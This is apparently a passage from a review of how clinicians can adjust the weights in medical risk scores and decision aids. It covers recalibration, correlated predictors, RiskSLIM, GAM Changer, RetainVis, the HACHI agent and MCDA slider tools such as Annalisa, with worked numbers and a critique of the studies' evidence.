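A correlation of 0.93 describes a whole group of patients, but an individual's score can still change considerably. Suppose a score adds breathing rate, urea and C reactive protein with weights of 3, 2 and 1. For simplicity, assume that the three are uncorrelated and normally distributed. One woman's breathing rate is one standard deviation below average, her urea is average, and her C reactive protein is two standard deviations above average.

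Her weighted total is −3 + 0 + 2, or −1. The standard deviation of such totals is √14, about 3.74, so she is 0.27 standard deviations below the average patient. With equal weights, her total is −1 + 0 + 2, or +1. The standard deviation is then √3, about 1.73, so she is 0.58 standard deviations above average. In a ward of 100 patients ranked from highest risk to lowest, she moves from about 61st place to about 28th. If the hospital has close monitoring for 30 patients, she gets it only with equal weights.

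The standardised score would move at least this far, up or down, for about 3 patients in 100. These patients have high values on some findings and lower values on others. A patient whose values are all high, or all average, stays in about the same position whatever the weights. A tool could flag patients with mixed findings, since their position depends on a choice of weights that the data may barely support.

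### Why the percentage is less forgiving

Correlation, like the AUROC, ignores scale. Critics of Dawes and Corrigan objected that correlation was the wrong measure because it ignores how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social decisions are comparative. For example, a university with a fixed number of places needs only the order of its applicants to choose the best ones.

Some medical decisions are like that, such as who should get the last intensive-care bed. Many others depend on whether the risk itself passes a threshold.

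In a logistic model with an intercept of −3 and a single variable, a finding with a coefficient of 0.8, a patient with the finding has a sum of −2.2 and a predicted risk of about 10%. If the doctor doubles the coefficient to 1.6, the same patient's sum becomes −1.4 and the predicted risk rises to about 20%. The AUROC doesn't change, because patients with the finding still rank above those without it.

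Statisticians usually correct a model by recalibrating it. They compare its predictions with what happened to a large group of patients, then adjust the model until the two agree. The simplest version changes only the intercept.

| Model | Risk without the finding | Risk with the finding | Expected events in 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 10.0% | 58 |
| Coefficient doubled | 4.7% | 19.8% | 78 |
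| Coefficient doubled, intercept adjusted | 3.5% | 15.1% | 58 |

The adjusted model predicts the right number of events overall, but its predicted risks are too low for one group and too high for the other. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes mean calibration from moderate calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. Moderate calibration requires predicted risk to match the event rate at every level of predicted risk.

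A fuller version of recalibration replaces the sum s with a + bs, where b stretches or shrinks the differences between patients. Here b = 0.5 and a = −1.5 would bring back the correct 4.7% and 10%, but only by undoing the doctor's change. In a model with several variables, b shrinks all of their effects by the same factor, so it can't correct only the one the doctor changed.

Recalibration needs the known outcomes of many patients, but a doctor at the bedside has one patient, whose outcome isn't known yet. A designer could store old records in the tool and have the software find a and b for every slider position. This is feasible because the same records would work for every position, but it would correct the percentages only for patients in general. The doctor moved the slider because of something about this patient. The records contain no group of past patients whose doctors moved it the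 same way for the same reason, so nobody can look up how often such patients had the event.

### Counting the same illness twice

Changing one weight is even riskier when variables are correlated. Urea and creatinine, for example, are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so patients with a high level of one often have a high level of the other. Hand shows algebraically how little a second, closely correlated variable adds. If two variables each correlate at 0.5 with the outcome, either alone explains 25% of the variance. Together they explain 50% if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only about 26% if they correlate at 0.9.

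Regression accounts for the overlap by splitting the shared effect between the coefficients. For example, a logistic model might have an intercept of −3 and coefficients of 0.7 for high urea and 0.7 for high creatinine, in a hospital where nearly all patients have both or neither. A patient with both has a sum of −1.6 and a predicted risk of about 17%.

A doctor might know from experience that patients with high urea have four times the usual odds of dying. That is correct in this hospital, because these patients nearly always have high creatinine too, and the two coefficients add up to 1.4, which multiplies the odds by about four. But the screen shows a coefficient of 0.7 for urea, which only doubles the odds. The doctor concludes that this is too low and raises it to 1.4. The patient's calculated risk becomes 29%, which is too high because the sum now counts much of the kidney failure twice.

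Newman explains that ordinary regression often gives coefficients that are too large or have the wrong sign when predictors correlate. The same hospital might get weights of 2.0 for creatinine and −0.6 for urea from a small sample. These still add up to 1.4, so a patient with both findings gets the same predicted risk of 17%. A doctor who removed the negative weight, as the pneumonia team could with asthma, would raise that prediction to 27%. Unlike the asthma weight, the urea weight would be an estimation error, so the fix is to estimate both weights again. Newman recommends doing this with ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and gave smaller errors than ordinary regression in the simulations.

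When variables are correlated, changing their weights changes patients' ranking less, as seen in the rise from 0.926 to 0.965, but changes their percentages more. Both effects occur because patients who are high on one variable tend to be high on the others. Raising one weight therefore mostly affects patients whose totals were already high, and pushes their percentages up further.

### Design consequences

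The flat maximum gives designers some freedom, since many sets of weights are almost equally accurate. Some researchers have called this a "curse of insensitivity", because it makes rival models hard to tell apart. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that the flat maximum is useful, because designers can choose the system that is cheapest to build or easiest to use. The 4C score's whole-number points are an example. Rozeboom similarly thinks that giving a weight a second digit of precision is generally a waste of effort.

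Discrimination changes little near the best weights, which also weakens the case for letting each doctor adjust predictive weights. If a team has estimated the weights from thousands of suitable patients, the score already discriminates almost as well as it can. Adjusting them can then improve discrimination only slightly, but it can easily double a patient's predicted risk. Larger improvements are possible when the score has a fault such as a weight with the wrong sign or a missing variable.

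Changing the weights on outcomes can affect a ranking more than changing the weights in a risk score, because the benefits and harms of treatments often conflict, while sicker patients tend to look worse on many of a risk score's variables. Bupropion could go from last place to first in Jack's ranking because it was the worst drug on remission and the best on weight gain. The other three drugs below escitalopram on remission were also worse than it on weight gain, so no weighting of those two outcomes could put them first. Dawes describes a similar limit in Denver, where officials chose a police bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

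Unlike Jack's slider, a tool that lets doctors change predictive weights changes some predicted risks. It can still keep the original percentage on the screen and present the altered score only as a test of how sensitive the patient's rank is to the weights.

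## How can clinicians change the weights inside a predictive model?

Few research tools for changing a model's weights ask a doctor to type in a new weight. Doctors more often have an opinion about something related, for example that a risk factor can't be protective, that a curve has an odd dip, or that the model leaves out the type of operation. The tools let doctors enter that opinion, and software works out the numbers. They differ in how much of the model a doctor can change, and in whether anyone has checked that the changed model predicts better.

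### Rules for a points table

Rounding regression coefficients to whole points often has little effect on how well a score ranks patients, but it can make the predicted risks much less accurate. Ustun and Rudin tested several rounding methods on 961 mammogram records, aiming for scoring tables with at most five variables. One common method scales the coefficients so that the largest is 5, then rounds them. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.846, but its predicted risks differed from the observed cancer rates by an average of 16 percentage points.

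Ustun and Rudin's own program, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding a finished model. It searches among tables of small whole numbers, for instance from −5 to 5, for the one that minimises this sum:

average logistic loss + C₀ × number of variables used

The logistic loss penalises confident mistakes. A patient who has the event adds 0.1 to the loss if the model predicted a risk of 90%, and 2.3 if it predicted 10%. The constant C₀ sets how much a variable must reduce the loss to be included in the table. On the mammogram records, RiskSLIM's AUROC was 0.843, about the same as with rounding, but its average error in predicted risk was only 5 percentage points.

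With 11 possible values for each of dozens of variables, no computer could try every table. RiskSLIM divides the tables into groups and calculates a lower limit on the loss of the tables in each group. It discards any group whose limit is higher than the loss of the best table found so far. When no groups remain, RiskSLIM has proved that no other table has a lower loss.

Clinicians set rules for which tables are allowed. The rules can cap the number of variables, stop a known danger from lowering the predicted risk, or require a predicted risk of at least 90% for patients with a certain combination of findings. Ustun and Rudin worked this way with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 brain-wave recordings from 41 hospitals. The first table had six items and an AUROC of 0.819. Some items required checking a long list of brain-wave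 patterns, so the doctors asked for at most four inputs and added other rules, for a total of 20 constraints. The new table's AUROC was 0.801. RiskSLIM had proved that no permitted table fitted its data better, so the doctors could attribute the drop to their own rules rather than a poor search. They could then decide whether a quicker score was worth the lower AUROC.

Editing the finished table by hand would be much cruder, because each point in the six-item score multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. Removing one point from a total of 3 lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 27%.

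RiskSLIM runs from a programming environment, which few doctors use. Profitlich and Sonntag's Berlin web page lets doctors run it through a form. The doctor chooses an event, variables, a time limit and a model size, and the page extracts the relevant records from the department's database and displays the resulting table. The form has no setting for the direction of a weight, so a doctor who sees a wrong sign can only drop the variable and try again. Profitlich and Sonntag also left for future work a feature that automatically splits the records into one set for building the model and another for testing it. Without it, a doctor could try ten lists of variables and keep whichever table looked best on the records that had produced it. They describe the page's design but report no results on accuracy or use.

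AutoScore, which researchers in Singapore published in 2020, gives clinicians a narrower task. It ranks the variables by usefulness, cuts the continuous ones into bands, fits a logistic regression and converts the result to points. Clinicians then inspect the bands and move the boundaries to values that make sense on a ward, and the program recalculates the points. For example, they might move an age boundary from 73 to 75. Jack, who is 74, would then drop into a lower band and probably lose points, although nobody had expressed a view about the risk at his age.

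### Redrawing a curve

A points table treats everyone in a band alike. A generalised additive model, the kind that Caruana's team fitted to the pneumonia records, has a curve for each variable instead:

log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve, made up in practice of many small steps, that converts a value such as temperature into an amount of risk. Because the model adds the curves together, someone can change one without changing the others.

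Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for changing a model's weights with a mouse, in *Interpretability, Then What?*. The doctor selects part of a curve and can drag it, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or delete its effect. Another button makes the selected part rise steadily while changing the curve as little as possible, with more weight given to steps that hold many patients.

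A physician on the team used the program to edit a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C), possibly because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked and so started treatment too late for the model to count it. The physician flattened the dip, fearing that it would make these children look healthier than they were. The curve for fast breathing had unexplained dips and a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need sepsis treatment. A straight line would have erased the plateau, but the steady-rise button removed the dips and kept it.

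Other edits were based more on priorities. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the program had a systolic blood pressure more than 20 units below normal for their age, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the risk for very low readings anyway, because a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate-cancer model in the opposite direction, since false alarms do more harm there. The blood-pressure edit builds a priority into a predictive weight, so the model may now overstate the risk for a child whose blood-pressure cuff slipped. A lower decision threshold would have avoided that, and a prompt to repeat the reading might have been better still.

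GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit. In a second session, the team worked on a pneumonia model that gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. They raised the risk curve for these patients to the level of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000, a drop that is easy to miss. But the edit affected only 28 patients, and the program can also show results for the selected patients alone. Another panel lists characteristics that are unusually common among them, which in this case included being female. The program saves each edit with a time and a note, lets users undo it, and makes them confirm every edit before saving the model. An auditor or regulator could read this history.

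These safeguards let a doctor see what an edit changed, but not whether the edit was correct. In both sessions, the 5,000 patients came from the model's own training data, and a good edit can lower measured accuracy, as in the asthma example.

Wang and colleagues tested the program's usability on seven data scientists, not clinicians, using a model of loan defaults. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to edit. Five thought it made sense that the model rated applicants with almost no debt as a higher risk, since they might have little experience of borrowing, but two of those five still removed the pattern. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

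### Feedback on one patient

Neural networks have no such curves to redraw. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, let users correct the network's explanation of a single prediction instead. Their network reads six months of a patient's visits and predicts whether a diagnosis of heart failure will follow. The screen shows how much each code for a diagnosis, drug or treatment contributed to the prediction. Users select codes that seem to count too little or too much, and the software adjusts the network in 10 to 20 small steps to reduce this quantity:

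loss = exp(contributions to lower − contributions to raise)

The formula doesn't include patient outcomes, so retraining pushes the chosen contributions in the direction the user asked for, whether or not that improves the predictions. The numbers it changes are tied to codes that patients share. If Jack's doctor raised the contribution of high blood pressure for Jack, it would also change for every other patient with that code.

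Kwon and colleagues picked two patients whom the network had misclassified, one with heart failure and one without, and corrected their contributions with medical experts' help. The mean predicted risk in a test set then rose from 0.812 to 0.814, which they call an improvement in performance. This is weak evidence, because mean predicted risk does not measure accuracy. Adding 0.002 to everyone's predicted risk would produce the same rise. Higher predictions are better for patients who go on to develop heart failure and worse for everybody else. The experts also knew the right answers for the two patients they corrected, and another pair might have moved the mean the other way.

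In a second demonstration, a fictional analyst raises the predicted risk for a patient the network had missed from 0.076 to 0.600, partly by deleting injuries from the patient's record and moving the dates of visits. Anyone who already knows the outcome can edit a record until the model predicts it. The medical experts who advised the project had doubts about using so much detail in the clinic. One said the contributions gave doctors more information to verify, which might hinder their decisions.

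*LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (Pandey, Jawade and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRACLE, a more recent system that predicts complications after lung-cancer surgery and takes feedback in ordinary sentences. A large language model, a program that generates text, writes remarks about the patient's risk factors. A second program converts the remarks into a list of 768 numbers. MIRACLE combines this list with two others of the same length, one from 17 clinical facts and one from 113 measurements of a CT scan. The clinical list has a weight of 0.5, and the other two have 0.25 each. A final network turns the combined list into a risk. If the surgeon rewrites the remarks, the risk changes at once.

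A surgeon could use this to add a detail the standard form has no box for, such as that Jack climbs four flights of stairs every day. But the three weights stay fixed, and the surgeon can't foresee how a sentence will change the 768 numbers. The network was trained only on remarks written by a language model, so a surgeon's terse note is unlike its training data. Rewording a remark without changing its meaning might also change the predicted risk.

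In 200 test patients, the best version of MIRACLE had an AUROC of 0.810, and logistic regression had 0.809. With so few patients, either figure could be off by about 0.06. Removing the remarks from another version lowered its AUROC from 0.809 to 0.786, so the text seemed to help the network, but only enough to match logistic regression. Pandey and colleagues did not measure whether surgeons' edits made the predictions more accurate. A surgeon could also keep rewriting the remarks until the risk matched their first impression, and the score would then give them no new information.

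### Weighing an expert's estimate against the data

GAM Changer applies a doctor's edit in full, however unsure the doctor is. Bayesian statistics offers a compromise by treating the expert's opinion as a second estimate with its own margin of uncertainty, called a prior. Suppose the data give a coefficient b with standard error s, and the expert expects m, give or take t. The combined estimate is an average that favours whichever source is more certain:

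combined estimate = (b/s² + m/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

For example, a small hospital's records might give a coefficient of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5, because few patients had the finding. If its doctors expect 0.8, give or take 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.68. With ten times as many patients, the standard error would fall to 0.16 and the combined estimate to 0.37.

The expert's influence therefore fades as records accumulate. This is sensible if the only problem is a shortage of data, but not if the data are misleading. Thousands of pneumonia records would have outweighed the doctors' opinion about asthma unless the doctors had claimed to be almost certain. Editing the model directly is better when the data are misleading.

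The formula also assumes that the expert's opinion is independent of the data, which is often untrue if the expert has just seen the model. Suppose chance has given a useless variable a coefficient of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4. An expert who had expected 0, also give or take 0.4, sees the 0.8 and reasonably settles on 0.4. If the software then combines that answer with the data as if it were independent evidence, it counts the data twice and gets 0.53, instead of the 0.4 it would get by counting each source once.

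Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. They asked 48 people how relevant particular words were for predicting the ratings in product reviews, while showing them the model's current estimates. People who see these estimates can reinforce the noise in them. To correct for this, the researchers assumed that people rationally combine their own knowledge with the displayed estimate, and subtracted the estimate's contribution from their answers. In the example above, this would recover the expert's original 0. The corrected answers led to better predictions than the uncorrected ones.

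The participants were judging reviews, but medical tools can create the same problem. Doctors using GAM Changer see a curve before they judge whether it looks right, and an experienced doctor can think of a reason for almost any bump in it.

A simple precaution is to ask clinicians for their judgments before showing them the data. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas and colleagues (2020) derived 126 rules from intensive-care records, each identifying a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians judged each group's risk of death relative to all the patients, and the team compared their answers with the actual death rates. The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. By examining the largest disagreements, the team found a miscoded variable and a hidden factor that was distorting some of the results. Removing rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed improved predictions for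 patients outside the training data and reduced the number of patients needed to train the model.

Their method uses expert opinion mainly to decide which rules to examine. A disagreement can also mean the clinicians are wrong, and some did misjudge the risks. A program that automatically dropped every disputed rule would lose any surprising findings that were true.

### Choosing among near-equal models

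Because of the flat maximum, many models fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. One definition includes every model of a given type whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible loss. If the best model has a loss of 0.300 and ε is 0.02, the set includes any model with a loss up to 0.306. Clinicians can then choose a model from the set for reasons other than accuracy, such as avoiding a slow blood test, knowing that its loss is at most 2% above the lowest possible.

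RiskSLIM produces only one table and has difficulty producing large ones. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a successor called GroupFasterRisk. It finds one good model with decimal weights, then searches for a varied pool of others that are nearly as accurate and meet the same constraints, and converts the best of them to whole-number points. Users can limit the number of variables and require that risk only rise or only fall as a measurement increases.

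Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on one collection of American intensive-care records and tested them on another. The scores predicted death about as well as APACHE IV, an established score, with at most a third as many parameters. They also allow finer adjustments than the seizure score. In a 15-variable table with listed totals up to 109, one point changes the odds of death by only about 10%. The results show how accurate the scores are, but not how well clinicians choose among them.

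FAIM, a method published in 2024, uses a similar idea to make predictions fairer. It generates a set of nearly optimal models, compares how differently each one treats groups such as men and women, and shows the results on a screen where clinicians can pick a model. The researchers tested it by predicting which emergency patients would need admission to hospital. The models it selected were less biased by the usual measures and still ranked patients well.

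Priorities can legitimately affect predictive weights in this way. A hospital can choose a fairer or cheaper model without pretending that a patient's risk is higher or lower than the data suggest. But two models in the set may still give Jack quite different risks. The set can also leave out the model that doctors need. If the data are misleading, correcting a weight may raise the measured loss so much that the corrected model no longer qualifies.

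### Steering an AI agent

Most of these methods start from a prepared list of variables. Doctors' notes contain far more possible variables than anyone could list, and language models can now search the notes for them. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, in which clinicians direct an AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself.

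The agent reads the notes, extracts key phrases and checks which are associated with the outcome. It uses these to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers each question for every patient from the notes. It then fits a logistic regression with each candidate question and keeps the one that predicts best. After the agent has replaced questions this way many times, doctors and data scientists review the model on a web page, which also shows the patients whose outcomes it predicted wrongly. They rewrite the agent's instructions or change the data, then run the agent again.

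Feng and colleagues tried this on two problems. The first was to identify brain injuries in children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. The second was to predict kidney injury in the week after general surgery.

| Round | Brain injury: the team's change | AUROC | Kidney injury: the team's change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard instructions | 0.92 | Standard instructions | 0.60 |
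| 2 | Removed children with an existing diagnosis or scan result; asked about the patient, not the note | 0.90 | Added surgical risks; asked for more specific questions | 0.70 |
| 3 | Required each weight to have the expected sign | 0.90 | Asked for precise definitions; added medicines | 0.73 |
| 4 | Gave two hospital campuses equal weight | 0.91 | – | – |

The highest AUROC for brain injury is the least trustworthy. In the first round, the agent found that a "brain bleed" predicted brain injury, but doctors usually know about a bleed only after a scan. Many of the children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. The team removed these children from the data, and the AUROC fell because the model now had to predict injuries that had not yet been diagnosed. A program that selected models only by accuracy would have kept the first one.

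The fourth round addressed the third model's weaker performance at the Mission Bay campus, which had supplied about a quarter of the children. The model's AUROC was 0.71 there, compared with 0.93 at the Oakland campus. The team made each Mission Bay child count about three times as much when the software estimated the weights. The AUROC rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 in Oakland. Treating the two campuses as equally important was a priority the team chose, but they applied it through the data and could check its effect on the predictions.

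In the kidney study, the first instructions told the agent to consider only the patient's characteristics, which left out the operation. A clinician would be unlikely to forget this, and adding it came with the largest gain in either study. The team then tested the models from all three rounds on patients from a later period, and the AUROCs were 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The third round made the questions clearer but did not improve prediction in these patients.

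Feng and colleagues also tested models built from a single round of brainstorming, without later feedback. These had AUROCs of 0.88 for brain injury and 0.70 for kidney injury, only 0.03 below HACHI's final models. The gap was wider in the later kidney patients, where the single-round model scored 0.67 and the final model 0.76. A stricter test of the clinicians' contribution would run the agent for the same number of rounds without them. All the clinicians and patients came from one university's hospitals. Another team might steer the agent differently.

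The study selected equal numbers of patients with and without each injury, so the models' percentages would need recalibrating before use. If 10% of surgical patients develop kidney injury, a raw prediction of 50% corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Each round of work took the team one or two hours, which is far too long for a decision about one patient but short for a model that may be used for thousands of patients.

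### The methods side by side

| Method | What clinicians change | What the software does next | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM | Rules that the table must obey | Finds the best table that obeys them | Four-input seizure score: AUROC 0.801, against 0.819 with six items | Large tables take too long to solve |
| AutoScore | Boundaries between bands | Recalculates the points | Researchers tested the finished scores | Moving a boundary can change a patient's points for no medical reason |
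| GAM Changer | The shape of a curve | Applies the edit and updates the accuracy | Two editing sessions; usability test with seven data scientists | Can't tell a good edit from a bad one if the data mislead |
| RetainVis | Contributions of medical codes for one patient | Retrains part of a neural network | Mean predicted risk rose from 0.812 to 0.814 | Retraining ignores patients' outcomes |
| MIRACLE | Written remarks about one patient | Converts the new text to numbers and updates the risk | AUROC 0.810, against 0.809 for logistic regression | Effect of surgeons' edits on accuracy is unknown |
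| Expert priors | An expected weight and its uncertainty | Averages it with the data | 48-person study of review ratings | Counts the data twice if experts have seen the model |
| Expert-augmented learning | Estimated risks for groups of patients | Filters out disputed rules | 15 clinicians judged 126 rules; predictions improved | May discard surprising but true findings |
| Near-equal models (GroupFasterRisk, FAIM) | The choice of model | Supplies a set of accurate candidates | Accuracy close to that of the best models | The set may exclude the model that doctors need |
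| HACHI | Instructions, data and the weight of each group of patients | Proposes new questions and refits the model | AUROC 0.91 for brain injury and 0.73 for kidney injury | One institution, and only past records |

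## How can clinicians weight the outcomes a model predicts?

Sliders like the one that reordered Jack's antidepressants let the user change only the outcome weights, not the predictions. Health economists call the general approach multi-criteria decision analysis. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (2026) divides it into several families of methods. The family most used in health decisions scores each option on each criterion, weights the criteria and combines the results into one total.

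### The formula and its assumptions

The antidepressant prototype that Kleinerman and colleagues tested uses this version of the weighted sum:

Sⱼ = (w₁v₁ⱼ + w₂v₂ⱼ + … + wₙvₙⱼ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Sⱼ is the total for drug j, each w is an outcome weight, and each v is the drug's score on one outcome, where higher is better. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only the ratios between the weights affect the total. Setting all four sliders to 2 gives the same ranking as setting them all to 5, and raising one slider reduces the share of the other three.

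Someone has to convert each prediction into a score before it can be weighted. For a side effect with a 5% risk, the designer can subtract 5 from 100 and use 95. Scoring other outcomes takes more judgment. *Patient decision aid based on multi-criteria decision analysis for disease-modifying drugs* (Kremer, Jongen and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype for Dutch patients with multiple sclerosis that scores every drug from 0 to 1 on each criterion. For safety, the older first-line drugs got 0.9, the newer ones, whose long-term effects doctors know less about, got 0.8, and most second-line drugs got 0.6. A drug got 0 for its effect on relapses or disability if it had not significantly outperformed placebo or if there were no data. Patients themselves rated how hard each drug would be to take.

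A patient using this aid can decide how much safety counts, but not whether a second-line drug's safety score is 0.6 or 0.3. That score depends partly on evidence about rare harms and partly on how bad the people who set it think those harms are, so a column that looks like data can contain an outcome weight.

The formula also assumes that trade-offs are linear, so that each extra percentage point of risk matters as much as the one before, but many people don't feel this way. Someone might treat a 3% and a 5% risk of weight gain as equally negligible and refuse any drug with a 50% risk. No slider position can represent that preference, because a weight high enough to rule out the 50% drug also penalises the 5% drug against the 3% one. It is simpler to exclude the 50% drug first and then weigh up the other two.

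Another assumption is that the importance of one outcome doesn't depend on the others. A patient might tolerate fatigue by itself but mind it much more if she were also gaining weight and too tired to exercise. Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may involve such interactions.

Designers can also count the same harm twice. Ostinelli and colleagues treat PETRUSHKA's three outcomes as independent, but one of them is stopping the drug for any reason, and side effects are a common reason. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, report a randomised trial of the tool in which 110 patients stopped their antidepressant within eight weeks, 61 of them because of adverse events. A drug that makes many patients feel sick can therefore lose points for both side effects and stopping,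 which gives side effects more influence than their official third of the weight.

### Annalisa, an early set of sliders

Annalisa, a web-based template from the early 2010s, brought this kind of weighting into clinical decisions. Dowie, Kjer Kaltoft and colleagues (2013), in *Towards generic online multicriteria decision support in patient-centred health care*, present it as a general tool that designers can set up for almost any medical decision. One panel of the screen has a slider for the importance of each criterion, and a second lists the estimated chance of each outcome under each option. The software calculates a weighted sum for each option, shows the sums as bars in a third panel, and offers the highest-scoring option as an "opinion".

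The first pilots were small. Ten general practitioners in Sydney, out of 60 approached, tried a version about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Seven found the template easy to use, and eight thought the tool would help them discuss screening with patients. The doctors who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in such software. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) as the basis for the development* (Pozo-Martin, 2015) describes a lung-cancer version of the decision aid, built with three clinicians at a Spanish hospital. Each clinician tried it in a simulated consultation, with a non-clinical staff member playing the patient. These pilots showed that doctors could operate the sliders, but could not show whether patients ended up with better treatment.

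Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support*, ran a much larger test, a randomised trial of 1,447 Australian men aged 40 to 69. Half used a version of Annalisa with five fixed criteria: loss of lifetime, needless biopsy, and urinary, bowel and sexual problems. The other half could choose from those five and five more: loss of health, overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble), the burden of treatment, the burden on carers, and regret. The men in both groups set their own weights.

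The tool favoured having a PSA test for 4.7% of the men given fixed criteria and 61.5% of the men who chose their own. The list of criteria caused this difference, since the men were randomly assigned to a version and the two groups probably had similar priorities to begin with.

Salkeld and colleagues attribute the change to the added criteria. Nearly half the men who could choose their criteria included all ten, and the average weight on loss of lifetime fell from 0.35 to 0.15. But a criterion's influence also depends on how much the options' scores differ on it. Suppose that, for one man, testing scores 1 point better than not testing on loss of lifetime and 20 points better on regret. With weights of 0.15 and 0.11, loss of lifetime adds 0.15 points to the case for testing and regret adds 2.2, even though he gave loss of lifetime more weight. Large screening trials don't usually measure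 regret or the burden on carers, so the ratings that helped reverse the recommendation may also have been among the least certain.

The men rated the quality of their decisions at 0.69 out of 1 with chosen criteria and 0.67 with fixed ones. The difference is statistically significant, but it is about a seventh of the 0.15 that the researchers had planned the trial to detect. Men also felt free to ignore the tool. Of those with fixed criteria, 59.5% said afterwards that they were likely to see a doctor about a PSA test within a year, almost the same as before, although the tool had advised nearly all of them against testing. Some of these men may have wanted only to discuss the test, not to have it. Among men who chose their criteria, the share who said they were likely to see a doctor rose from 58.1% to 68.3%.

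Annalisa's designers didn't require users to look at the probabilities. Salkeld and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that many people misread probabilities, so it is kinder to ask users only what matters to them and let the software do the rest. But "how much do you care about sexual problems?" has no clear answer until users know how much more common these problems are with one option than with the other.

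### Sliders, fixed weights or plain probabilities

All the men in the Annalisa trial had sliders, so it couldn't show whether sliders are better than weights set by someone else. Kleinerman and colleagues compared the two, along with a third design that had no weights. They recruited 28 clinicians, mainly through professional networks in Israel, Canada and the United States, and 22 finished (13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care physicians). The study ran online between June and August 2022, and the results appeared in July 2026.

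Each physician treated Jack and two other invented patients. Emma is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression, stress at work and passive thoughts of suicide, and she is very worried about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. Sara has severe depression and often thinks about suicide. For each patient, the physician read the case, chose one of the five antidepressants unaided, then used one of the three designs and chose again. Every physician used a different design for each patient, and the researchers randomised which design went with which patient.

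All three designs used the same predictions for a given patient. One showed only charts and tables of the predicted probabilities. Another ranked the drugs using fixed weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for each patient. The third also ranked the drugs, but the physician set the weights with sliders and the ranking updated immediately.

| Design | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Average time | Said they changed their choice | Changed their recorded choice |
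|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 405 seconds | 12 of 22 | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
| Experts' fixed weights | 3.41 | 321 seconds | 8 of 22 | 3 of 19 (15.8%) |
| Physician's own sliders | 4.18 | 356 seconds | 13 of 22 | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |

The usefulness ratings are the best evidence for sliders. Both differences favouring sliders were statistically significant, but Kleinerman and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the three sets of ratings as coming from different people, when the same 22 physicians gave all of them. This error usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it probably doesn't account for the preference. A test for repeated ratings, such as Friedman's, would have given more trustworthy p-values.

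Interviews with three of the physicians suggest why some disliked the fixed weights. One said that weighting outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". But a primary care physician preferred the fixed weights because "it felt like magic", and wondered what the AI was for if doctors had to set the weights themselves.

Using the sliders took nearly six minutes on average. The times varied too much for the study to tell whether the three designs differed, so it doesn't show that sliders take no extra time. PETRUSHKA, whose main weights are fixed, takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

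The changes of treatment are much weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. The 22 physicians worked through 66 cases, but the system recorded a first choice in only 56 (84.8%). The published percentages then correspond to changes in 5 of 19 cases with plain probabilities, 3 of 19 with fixed weights and 6 of 18 with sliders. Even if each case had come from a different physician, a gap as large as the one between fixed weights and sliders would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.27).

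The physicians' own accounts don't match the records either. They reported changing their choice in 33 of the 66 cases, while the system recorded 14 changes. Ten cases had no recorded first choice, and even if the physicians changed their minds in all ten, the total would be only 24. So in at least nine cases, a physician reported a change but ended with the drug they had first chosen. Perhaps some of them thought they were being asked whether the tool had influenced their thinking.

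Kleinerman and colleagues attribute the low rate of change with fixed weights to experts dismissing a system that dictates the rules. They may be right, but the rate would also be low if the three psychiatrists' weights usually ranked the physician's first choice highest. A high rate with sliders is just as hard to interpret, since a physician can move them until the favoured drug ranks first. One participant said the tool "confirmed the decision I had in mind".

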